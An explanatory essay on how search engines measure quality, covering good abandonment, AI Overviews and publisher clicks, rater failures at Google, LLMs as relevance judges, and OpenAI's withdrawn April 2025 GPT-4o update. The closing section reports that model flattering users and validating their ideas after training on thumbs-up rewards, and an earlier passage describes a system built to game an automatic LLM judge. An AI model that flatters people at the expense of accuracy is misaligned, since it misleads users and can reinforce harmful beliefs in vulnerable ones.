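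(½ + ½ × ½) − ½ = 0.25

If the analyst leaves out ties, the score rises to 0.5, the highest possible. Counting reworded queries would at best show no difference between the groups, because both found what they wanted.

Haahr gave this ambiguity as one reason Google also uses raters. A rater looking at the results page can see that the snippet contains the answer. But the rating has to cover the snippet as well as the page behind it. If raters scored only the two pages, both would score well and the rankings would tie.

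B may not be the better ranking if a snippet leaves out a qualification that the full page includes, such as a warning that follows the dose of a medicine. The example works best for facts that fit in a line or two, such as a telephone number or an exchange rate.

### How often users may leave satisfied

Google had studied the problem several years earlier. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) defined an abandoned query as one with no click and no further query in the next 24 hours. They randomly sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of Google's logs in September and October 2008. Phones and PCs each contributed 400 queries from the United States, 400 from Japan and 1,000 from China.

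The researchers could not tell from the logs what people had wanted, so they judged the queries themselves. They first asked, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could answer it. "1 USD in GBP" passed this test, while "myspace.com" failed because the user wanted to visit the site. The table includes the queries they marked "maybe", such as "baby come back", which might have been a search for song lyrics.

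| Country | Abandoned phone queries a results page could answer | Abandoned PC queries a results page could answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits on good abandonment. The researchers then checked the results pages Google actually returned and found that they clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable queries from phones and 56% of those from PCs. For "taxi fare nyc from la guardia", for example, a results page could have given the fare, but Google's did not.

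The 23-point gap between devices in the American samples, which had 400 queries each, is more than six standard errors, too large to be chance. Li and colleagues suggested that phone users avoided opening pages, which was slow and clumsy in 2008, and also asked simpler questions. Weather accounted for 18% of the answerable queries from Chinese phones but less than 1% of those from Chinese PCs.

The exact percentages are less certain because they depend on guesses about what searchers wanted. One of the researchers had recently searched for "iupui" during a basketball game. The researchers would have classified that query as a search for the university's website, but he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he found the answer on the results page. The 24-hour rule also excludes anyone who checked the weather and searched for something else an hour later, so the sample probably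 contains too many occasional searchers.

Even so, the study was a strong argument against treating every abandoned search as a failure, and Huffman was well placed at Google to act on it.

### Attempts to detect good abandonment

A cautious way to handle the ambiguity is to ignore any search that the results page might have answered. Chuklin and Serdyukov (2012), in *Potential Good Abandonment Prediction*, tried this at the Russian search engine Yandex. They had people label 1,500 abandoned queries, then trained a model to predict the labels from the topic, the wording and what earlier users did. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for assuming that no query could be answered without a click.

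For live experiments, they kept only the queries that the model was most confident needed a click. The model made no mistakes on these queries in their tests, but they made up only about 7% of the sample. Using so few queries would make the margin of error almost four times as large (1/√0.07 ≈ 3.8), so a company would need about 14 times as much traffic to get the same precision. The method also discards the searches that a new answer on the results page is supposed to improve, so it can stop good abandonment from counting against a change but can't count it in the change's favor.

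Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, looked for signs of satisfaction in how people handled their phones. They gave 60 participants five small tasks, such as finding a sports score, and recorded what was on the screen and when the participants swiped. They estimated the reading time for an answer by adding up, over every view of the screen,

seconds visible × (visible area of the answer / area of the screen)

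An answer's reading time is the time it spends on screen multiplied by the share of the screen it fills, so an answer that fills half the screen for six seconds gets three seconds. Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. But people who spent longer on an answer, relative to its size, tended to be more satisfied, and people who swiped a lot tended to be less satisfied. Both correlations were weak.

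A model that combined such signals with information about the query and session correctly classified 75% of the participants' abandoned queries, compared with 68% for labelling every one a failure. On a larger set of queries from real users, which paid judges had labelled, the model was right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for labelling every query a failure. The first two judges to label a query agreed only 73% of the time, so even people often could not tell whether a user had left satisfied.

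A model this inaccurate can still be useful for comparing large groups. In the study with participants, it recognized 78% of the satisfied searches and wrongly counted 26% of the others as satisfied. If the true share of satisfied searches is *p*, the model would report

0.78p + 0.26(1 − p) = 0.26 + 0.52p

A real gain of 10 points would therefore appear as a gain of about 5 points, which a large experiment could easily detect. But this works only if the model makes the same mistakes in both groups. If a new layout keeps a longer answer on the screen, the model's estimate of satisfaction may rise even when the answer is no better.

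Williams and colleagues could have raised the accuracy to 78% by including features such as whether the page had a weather box. They left these out of the main model because including them would let a search engine improve its score just by showing more weather boxes.

*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) added a machine-learned estimate of good abandonment to a measure of search success, again using what was visible on the screen. In a live Microsoft experiment with millions of users, counting good abandonment significantly affected how the measure performed.

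### The dispute over clicks after AI Overviews

AI Overviews, which Google introduced in 2024, make the problem in Haahr's example much larger. The user often gets a summary of several pages above the ordinary results, instead of a line from one page. If users stop there, the publishers of those pages lose visits, so the argument is partly about money as well as how to measure search quality.

On August 6, 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks from search to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks". These are a form of long click and have the same weaknesses.

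The post dismissed unnamed third-party reports of steep declines as inaccurate and often based on flawed methods, but included no figures of its own. It did not give the number of clicks, the time a user had to stay, or separate results for searches with and without an AI Overview. Without the separate results, a stable total reveals little about what AI Overviews do, because

total clicks = number of searches × clicks per search

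Reid wrote that people were searching more, and conceded that someone who asks when the next full moon is may not click. If searches grow by 10% and clicks per search fall by 9%, total clicks barely change.

Two weeks earlier, the Pew Research Center had published evidence that people click less when they see an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the research in more detail. The researchers tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of the almost 69,000 different Google searches in the data produced an AI Overview.

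| After visiting a results page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the length and form of the query and each person's habits. But they could not show that AI Overviews caused the drop, since Google may show them for questions where people would not have clicked on a result anyway. The researchers retrieved the results pages in April, so some people who searched in March may have seen a different page. A person who ended a session may have been either satisfied or fed up.

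### An experiment that removed the answers

The best causal evidence comes from the field experiment that PPC Land reported. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

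| Searches | Clicks per search, AI Overviews shown | Clicks per search, AI Overviews removed | No click, shown | No click, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google had an AI Overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Google had none | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |

The AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. The small differences on other searches were not statistically significant, as expected if the two groups were otherwise alike. Almost all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them.

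Google had an AI Overview for 42% of searches in the study. If the overviews didn't affect clicks on other searches, total clicks fell by about 16%, and people would have had to search about 18% more to make up the loss. Agarwal and Sen found no change in how much people searched. This doesn't disprove Google's statement, which covered an earlier year and phones as well as computers. People may also take longer than two weeks to learn that they can ask more questions. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that extra searches make up for the lost clicks.

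The revised version of the study, from June 2026, estimates the loss of clicks at 39.8% and tests Google's claim about quality more directly. If AI Overviews mainly removed clicks by people who wanted a quick fact, the remaining visitors should have stayed longer and returned to the results less often. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports no measurable difference in either, or in bounce rates, the share of visitors who leave a site almost at once. If the share of long clicks stayed the same while total clicks fell by about 40%, the number of long clicks on those searches also fell by about 40%.

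Removing the AI Overviews sent far more visitors to websites but did not change how people rated their search experience, including the quality of the results and the ease of finding information. In one respect, Haahr's example predicts this, because people who lost the answer at the top could still find it by clicking.

The headline of Radsch's opinion piece *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) goes further and says that AI Overviews give users nothing. The survey can't establish that, because it asked about search as a whole after two weeks in which more than half of the searches were unaffected. Google's usage study found that people respond to changes in quality that they don't consciously notice. Users may also save time without rating search more highly. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites two randomized experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed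 for a task. The extension also did not work on phones, where good abandonment seems to be most common.

### What Google has published since

In June 2026, Google began giving site owners reports on how often their sites appear in its AI features (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026), and it added clicks on December 1. According to Wilson-Beales's *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026), Google says that half of the sites that appear in these features every day have a higher click-through rate (the share of appearances that lead to a click) there than in search overall.

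Wilson-Beales did not find this for most of the sites he checked, though he cautioned that they were not a fair sample. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an early check of ten sites, in which the combined click-through rate for Google AI was less than half that of ordinary web search. These results can all be true, because Google's statement gives equal weight to small and huge sites, while a combined rate depends mostly on the sites that appear most often.

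None of these rates can settle the dispute. A site may get a good click-through rate inside AI Overviews and still lose more visitors from the ordinary results below them than it gains. Measuring that loss would require Google to publish results for a control group that didn't see AI Overviews, as the field experiment did. It would be especially useful to follow such a group for several months and count searches, clicks and long clicks separately.

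The effects may also differ greatly between sites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, contrasts its findings with other research that found a positive effect on activity at Reddit. It suggests Reddit may benefit because AI Overviews often cite it, though it doesn't usually rank near the top. A stable total could therefore hide large losses for some publishers.

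### Judging AI answers before launch

Good abandonment is harder to recognize with an AI Overview than with a weather box, because the answer may be wrong. Someone who believes a false answer leaves the page just as someone with a correct one does. In the experiments that Aral and colleagues cite, people relied too heavily on the AI tools when the tools made mistakes. In their own comparison, AI search cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. A rater can check an answer and its sources, so the case for raters is stronger here than in Haahr's example, where both pages were right.

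Google has raters judge such answers in side-by-side comparisons before launch, and its rater guidelines now cover AI Overviews. It also decides query by query whether to show an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Google's statement that they appear where its systems have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". This condition for showing an answer doesn't reveal how Google decides whether a new version of the system is better than the old one.

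Reid described other kinds of evidence in a Wall Street Journal podcast, transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Watch Google's Liz Reid Interviewed By WSJ On AI Search* (2025). Google asks users what they want, tests changes in experiments, watches how people act, and lets its systems learn from that behaviour. She was explaining why Google now shows more forums and short videos, but the same methods could apply to AI answers.

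Her main argument for AI Overviews was that they lead people to search more. She said that when answers are easy to get, people ask questions they would not have bothered with before. She also wrote in her August 2025 post that people were happier with search, but she gave no survey results.

Google has not made clear which measure counts most when it evaluates AI answers. In 2023, before it introduced AI Overviews, its primary measure of search quality was IS, the score based on raters' judgments. Reid's public case emphasizes usage growth more, but Google may use different criteria in a launch review. If Google relied mainly on the number of searches, it would risk the mistake that Bing's bug exposed, since people also search more when an answer doesn't help them. The measure is also commercially convenient. Reid said that AI Overviews can reduce ad clicks for some queries, but that the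 additional searches roughly make up for it.

Microsoft's published research favours a measure of user behaviour that gives credit for good abandonment. But its 2016 work predates AI-written answers in Bing and doesn't show how Microsoft now weighs such a measure against raters' grades. Microsoft would also have to recalibrate the measure for AI answers, because a long answer takes more time to read whether or not it is correct.

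## Cases in which the raters were wrong

Raters can see when a results page answers a question without a click, but they also approve of results that hardly anyone would want. Paul Haahr described two such failures in the 2016 talk where he compared pages P1 and P2. Both failures led Google to change what it asks of raters.

### A map to a fertilizer company

For the query "texas farm fertilizer", a brand name, Google showed three local results and a map at the top of the page, pointing to the company's headquarters. According to Sugarrae's notes, Haahr thought it unlikely that the searcher wanted to go there, because home improvement stores sell the product. Yet on average the raters graded the map close to "highly meets", the second-best of the five Needs Met grades.

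Google was running a series of experiments that showed maps more often, and raters kept mistakenly scoring the maps highly. One such rating would have done little harm, but the repeated mistake made the whole series look successful.

The map's position made the mistake more costly. Haahr said that Google's metrics count the second result half as much as the first, the third one-third as much, and so on. In a weighted average of five results, the first therefore carries

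1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 44%

of the weight. If a map deserves 0 points out of 100 and raters give it 70, the score for that query comes out about 31 points too high.

Google noticed what Haahr called a pattern of losses, a type of query on which the results kept getting worse. It is unclear whether Google found the pattern in users' behaviour or engineers saw it by reading the results. Google then added examples to the guidelines, including radio stations, newspapers and a lottery office, to tell raters that a map is a bad result if the user is not going to visit the place. Raters were to give such maps the lowest grade.

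Haahr also said that when Google does something puzzling, it is usually trying to make its results look more like the ones its guidelines describe. A gap in the guidelines can therefore become a fault in the search engine. Rewriting the guidelines corrects future ratings, but Google reuses old ones, so it presumably also had to discard or replace the ratings already given to maps.

### Content farms and the origin of page quality

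The second failure lasted longer, from 2009 to 2011. During that time, Google received many complaints about low-quality content while its scores from raters went up. Much of this content came from content farms, publishers that produce large numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches. One of Haahr's slides showed a Salon article headlined "Google News Gets Gamed by a Crappy Content Farm".

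Unlike in the fertilizer case, the raters understood what users were looking for. Google was measuring relevance, and the content farms' pages scored well on it. An article called "How to remove a wine stain" is relevant to someone who types those words, even if its author knows nothing about stains. As Haahr put it, low-quality content can be very relevant.

Google solved this by defining an explicit measure of quality and giving raters a separate slider for it. Suppose a content farm's article scores 80 for relevance and 20 for quality, while a specialist's article scores 70 and 90. A metric based on relevance alone favours the content farm by 10 points. If Google weights the two scores equally, the specialist's article averages 80 and the content farm's 50. Engineers could also develop ranking signals for quality separately from those for relevance, and check each against its own ratings.

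This led to the page quality metric that, according to Pandu Nayak, tends to improve when clicks get slightly worse. His testimony suggests that live experiments might not have exposed the content farms any sooner, since people were probably clicking on their articles. The warning came from complaints rather than from ratings or clicks. Complaints are a poor way to compare two rankings, because few users write them and those who do are not typical, but they can reveal something a company has failed to measure.

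### What raters have no way of knowing

Better guidelines can't give raters knowledge that they lack. A slide in an internal presentation about the language model BERT contrasted the years of experience users have with a topic and the few minutes raters have. The slide was headed "Rapid progress is straining evaluation", according to the transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. As ranking improves, more of the remaining gains may depend on differences that only someone who knows the subject would notice.

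Relying on Google's usage study, Nayak replied that IS still seems to be "well correlated with helpfulness to users at large". The slide and the reply are compatible, because the average can rise even when results get worse for a small group. Suppose experts make 5% of searches, and a change makes results 4 points worse for them and 1 point better for everyone else. The average rises by 0.75 points (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4), and usage may well rise too. Nayak's evidence supports using IS to judge the search engine as a whole, but it is much weaker support for trusting raters on a change that mainly affects specialist queries.

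Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, collected several similar warnings from other Google documents for the government. One from 2018 warns that raters may not understand technical queries and can't accurately judge how popular anything is. It has the same date as *Ranking for Research*, the staff presentation that listed the shortcomings of live experiments, so Google probably warned its researchers about both kinds of evidence in the same talk. A 2021 document tells staff that IS is only "an approximation of user utility".

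According to the 2021 material, raters also undervalue new pages because they sometimes pay too little attention to how fresh a result is or don't know what was happening when someone made the search. In testimony recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *U.S.A. et al v. Google LLC Nov 15 2023 Bench Trial* (2023), Oard explained that raters may be judging a query two weeks after it was made and can't forget what they have learned since.

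His example was the query "nice pictures". Most people who type it want attractive images, perhaps for a presentation. On the day of a terrorist attack in Nice, France, they mainly wanted news and pictures from the city. Some users who got the wrong pictures would have added "France" and searched again, and others would have looked only at the pictures from Nice. A system called Instant Glue, which uses the last 24 hours of user data and updates in about ten minutes, could learn the new meaning from this behaviour. A rater who saw the query in an ordinary week would have had no reason to think of the attack.

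Oard did not want Google to stop using raters. He told the court that users "might go after clickbait" when a search engine wants to show high-quality content, and that raters are better at judging this. His agreement is significant because he was an expert testifying against Google, and most of the evidence for its distrust of clicks comes from the company itself. He also said he could not recall a ranking component's launch report that lacked a live experiment. Google therefore seems to have routinely checked its raters against users, even though it gave the raters' scores priority.

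### Teaching to the test

Oard's main objection to IS concerned a comparison between Google and Bing. Google had hired another professor, Edward Fox, to find out how much its search quality depended on user data. Fox retrained six ranking components on much less data and measured the effect with a version of IS that covers the top five results. The score fell by 0.113 points, within the margin of error of 0.117. Google's lead over Bing on the same measure was 3.924 points, so the loss was only about 3% of the lead. This suggested that Google was ahead mostly for reasons other than user data.

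Oard replied that the lead itself was probably overstated, partly because Google was "teaching to the test". All six components had learned from raters' judgments as well as from user data. For example, Google sets some of the values in Navboost to maximize IS. IS is proprietary, so Bing tunes its ranking to a different measure.

He compared the two companies to driving schools in the United States and Britain. Each school's students would do better on their own country's test, even if all of them were equally good drivers. In the same way, Google learns to give better results and also learns the peculiarities of IS. If a search engine's *bonus* is the number of points it gains from those peculiarities alone, then

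measured lead = real lead + (Google's bonus − Bing's bonus)

If Google's real lead were 3.2 points, and Google got a bonus of 0.7 while Bing got none, the measured lead would be 3.9. Oard said the bonus was a natural effect of training, not a deliberate distortion, and that Bing would probably overrate itself if it did the measuring.

Google hides a set of about 5,000 randomly sampled queries from its engineers so that they cannot improve the results for those queries alone. This precaution does not remove the bonus in Oard's argument, because raters judge the hidden queries by the same guidelines. If raters overrate maps, a system that has learned to show more maps will score well even on queries that its engineers have never seen.

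Oard gave two further reasons to doubt the size of the lead. About a third of the queries came from desktop computers, but raters saw all the results as they would appear on a phone, which may have hidden features that Bing had designed for larger screens. In a Google side-by-side test from 2020, raters found the two search engines comparable on desktop.

The other problem was that Google had to collect Bing's results automatically. A Google document from July 2020 says that Bing did not receive the user's location in such a test, which made Google look much better. It also describes a fault that favored Bing. When raters compared live pages, Bing's included maps and listings while Google's showed only links. If the desktop test used that method too, it may have been unfair to Google.

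Oard could not say how much smaller the real lead was, although he doubted that the three problems together would cut it in half. He suggested that each company measure both search engines by its own method, so an outsider could see how much the conclusions differed.

In cross-examination that afternoon, Google's lawyer concentrated on the collection problem and did not take up the driving school argument, according to the transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Oard conceded that he had not calculated the problem's effect on the 3.9 points, and the lawyer pointed to Fox's statement that Google had since fixed its trouble collecting Bing's pages. The lawyer also asked whether a test with raters was more likely than a live experiment to show a large gap between the companies. Oard said he had no preconceived notion either way.

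A 2014 email is better evidence for Google. In it, Microsoft staff discussed Bing's own side-by-side tests, which had found a "large deficit" compared with Google on phones. The lawyer showed Oard the email to argue that Bing's problems came from poor design, not a lack of data. Teaching to the test cannot explain the deficit, because Microsoft ran the tests itself and Google could not have tuned its ranking to them. Google's lead on phones was therefore real in 2014, but this does not establish its size in 2022, when Google measured the 3.9 points.

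In a filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*, Google wrote that the government acknowledged it as the highest-quality general search engine in the country. After the trial, Google's *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) still cited Fox's experiment as evidence that Bing would not improve with more data. It also cited what happened when Bing doubled in size through its deal to supply Yahoo's results.

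Oard's point about teaching to the test makes little difference to Fox's arithmetic. Even if the real lead were only half as large, the measured loss of 0.113 points would be about 6% of it instead of 3%. Oard's other criticisms matter much more to that dispute: Fox had retrained only six components and could not measure how user data had helped engineers over the years. Teaching to the test matters more as a reason not to treat IS as a neutral way to compare companies.

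### The comparison shopping sites

When Google rewrote its guidelines after the fertilizer query, it had no obvious commercial reason to want lower ratings for maps of company headquarters. The case of comparison shopping sites is more awkward because these sites, which list prices from many stores, compete with Google's own shopping service.

In a memorandum of August 8, competition staff at the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2012) recommended a complaint against Google, but the commissioners closed the investigation. The agency later accidentally sent every other page of the staff report to the Wall Street Journal, according to Trusted Reviews' *FTC Staff report on Google Antitrust investigation*.

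A footnote quoted in International Business Times' *Google Search Results* confirms that raters objected at first, when Google wanted to demote all comparison shopping sites. They gave negative feedback on "such a widespread demotion", and Google then introduced the version of its "diversity" algorithm that was in use when the staff wrote the report. On this evidence alone, the raters did their job, because Google dropped the broader change after they objected to it.

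According to a less flattering press account quoted in MarTech's *FTC Report*, Google drew up a list of competing sites and demoted them from the top ten results, and users in tests disliked the changes. These "users" were probably the raters in the footnote. The feedback became "slightly positive" only after Google adjusted its algorithm at least four times and changed the "ranking criteria".

An opinion piece in the NZ Herald says instead that Google changed its "rating criteria". Changing the ranking criteria would be a normal part of developing an algorithm, but changing the rating criteria would mean that Google had changed the test after failing it. The footnote mentions neither change, so it does not show which account is right.

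Even if the test stayed the same, a slightly positive result on the last of several attempts would be weaker evidence than the same result on the first. Suppose Google tried five versions that made no real difference, and each had a 5% chance of getting a good score by luck. The chance that at least one would get a good score is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Google replied in 2015 that the leaked pages were half of one document, written by half of the FTC's case teams. The agency's economists had written a separate memo, and according to Luu, they believed many of Google's actions had been good for consumers. In a later reply, Google's legal department pointed out that all five commissioners, from both parties, had concluded that Google designed its search changes to improve quality and that the changes had probably benefited consumers (Lipscomb 2021, *The 2012 FTC staff papers*).

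That conclusion is about the development of Google's search as a whole and does not explain what happened in these tests. Google could have had a legitimate reason to change the instructions to raters, for example if raters were scoring pages one at a time and not noticing that the results were a list of near-identical shopping sites. But a company can give the same explanation whenever it dislikes a rating. Evidence that did not depend on the instructions, such as whether shoppers found what they wanted more quickly, would have been more convincing.

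### Language models as raters

Search companies have since begun to use language models as raters. Paid raters have to guess what a stranger wanted, which was the problem in the fertilizer case. *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Bing addressed this. The team collected careful feedback from real searchers about which results were useful, then developed instructions that made a language model's grades agree with that feedback. The model could then grade far more results than any company could ask its users about.

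The model's grades matched the searchers' own feedback better than outside raters' grades did, and they cost a fraction as much. Rankers trained on the model's grades were also notably better. But just paraphrasing the instructions could change their accuracy, so a company needs reliable feedback from searchers to know whether a new wording has helped. A mistake in the instructions could also affect every grade, whereas thousands of human raters will at least interpret a bad guideline in different ways.

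In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) tested an open version of Bing's method at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the U.S. government's standards institute. They compared 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The model's grades put the systems in much the same order as human assessors' grades did, although the humans were stricter. Having people grade with the model's help did not clearly improve agreement.

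Two sets of judgments can put systems in the same order even if they differ on individual pages. If the model scores every system 10 points too high, the order stays the same. An error that favours some systems over others can change the order, and such errors are more likely when the search engine itself uses a language model to rank pages.

Suppose people would give page X 60 points and page Y 70, but a language model overrates X by 15 because X is fluent and repeats the words of the query. A ranker built on that model puts X first, with 75 points to Y's 70. If the same model is the judge, it also scores X above Y, so the evaluation misses the error. Testing more queries will not reveal the problem, since the ranker and the judge will give matching scores on those too. This is a stronger form of teaching to the test, because the two can share errors even if nobody tuned one to the other.

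*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found evidence that language models acting as judges were significantly biased towards rankers that also used language models. The judges also had difficulty telling apart systems that differed only slightly, which is a serious limitation for a company whose typical launch changes quality by a small fraction of a point. Unlike some earlier studies, the paper did not find that the judges were biased against AI-written text.

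*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) showed that a team could exploit the problem deliberately. Clarke and Dietz designed a system to do well with an automatic judge and entered it in the TREC evaluation, where it got an artificially high score. They argued that the close agreement Upadhyay and colleagues had found might not last once developers started optimizing for the model's grades.

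Language models' grades also differ from what clicks reveal. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* reports that rankers trained on clicks did better on common queries, while those trained on language models' grades did better on less common ones. Clicks were also more useful for learning which pages were authoritative or of high quality. This is surprising given Nayak's testimony about clickbait, although he was describing only small changes to a ranking that Google had already tuned.

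Newer language models will probably make fewer mistakes as raters than the ones in these studies. But a search engine can use the newer models for ranking too, so its ranker and its judge may still make the same mistakes. Bing's method offers a partial safeguard, as long as the company keeps collecting feedback from searchers and tests the judge on queries and results that weren't used to write its instructions.

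## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that users liked but some of its own expert testers did not. It followed the users' preference and released the update. Three days after completing the release, it began to withdraw the update because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

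Nayak and Cutts described conflicts between raters and clicks at Google without naming a launch, but OpenAI publicly explained its GPT-4o update within a week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, is a short apology, which the software developer Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from May 2, covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

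### A reward for thumbs-up data

OpenAI first trains a chat model on a large body of text, then trains it to imitate good replies written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's final behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

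The April update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single replies. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

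OpenAI has not published the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the training favours the honest reply as long as

0.2 × (1 − w) > 0.4 × w

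which is true when *w* is below one-third. At a weight of 0.25, the honest reply is still ahead, by 0.15 to 0.10. Now suppose that another change in the same update narrows the primary signal's preference for honesty from 0.2 to 0.1. That would do no harm by itself, but with the thumbs signal at 0.25 the flattering reply is now ahead, by 0.10 to 0.075.

OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. In the example, an engineer who tested either change alone would also have found nothing wrong. The combined model therefore needed its own test for sycophancy.

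### What the checks found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, and a version that staff came to call HH stood out.

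| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
| Live experiment | Thumbs, users' choices between two replies, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
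| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it was slightly off |

None of these checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

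It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the New York Times account, which is less favourable to the company, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had told colleagues that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

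Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. The employees were also speaking after the update had failed, and may have remembered a vague unease as more precise than it was. But if they remember correctly, OpenAI overruled a specific objection that turned out to be right.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though its evaluations and live experiment had gone well. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

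Three of the four checks favoured release, which made the decision easier to defend at the time than it is now. But those three checks provided little independent evidence about whether the model was sycophantic. The offline and safety evaluations did not test for sycophancy, so good scores could not rule it out. A more sycophantic model would also get better results in the live experiment if people approved of flattery.

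OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data in both the training and the live experiment. Oard's point about "teaching to the test" applies here, because a model trained to earn users' approval should do well when the company measures approval. A good result shows that the training worked, but not that the replies got better.

The rate at which users returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to come back daily to HH. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

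At Bing, a similar measure, sessions per user, eventually showed that an old ranking was worse, even though people made more queries per session with it. In OpenAI's experiment, the return rate was higher for the version that the company had to withdraw. People usually go to a search engine to get something done, so coming back is a fair sign that it helped, but they may come back to a chatbot because it praises them or keeps the conversation going. OpenAI could not have avoided its mistake just by replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with the return rate.

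The gain in usage also made user feedback commercially attractive. In the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) quote someone who worked on the model as saying that the approach had produced a "'wow' bump" in engagement. The remark seems to be about training GPT-4o on user feedback in general, so it does not show how much HH alone added.

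Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. After August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a live experiment with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Their ratings could hardly change the average, and they may well give a thumbs-up to a response that confirms a delusion.

### From release to withdrawal

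OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The company expected the change to be subtle and did little to announce it, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved intelligence and personality.

Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

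People in the live experiment liked a model that many others complained about days later. One possible explanation is that people who complain publicly are not a random sample, so most users may have liked the update while a vocal minority hated it. Another is that flattery is more convincing in private. A person in the live experiment rated a reply without seeing the replies other people got, whereas people who compared replies online soon discovered that the model praised everybody's ideas.

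OpenAI said on April 29 that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise probably becomes tiresome with repetition, but users began complaining almost at once, so they did not need long experience with the model to notice the problem. As with content farms in Google's results, complaints alerted the company to something it had not been measuring.

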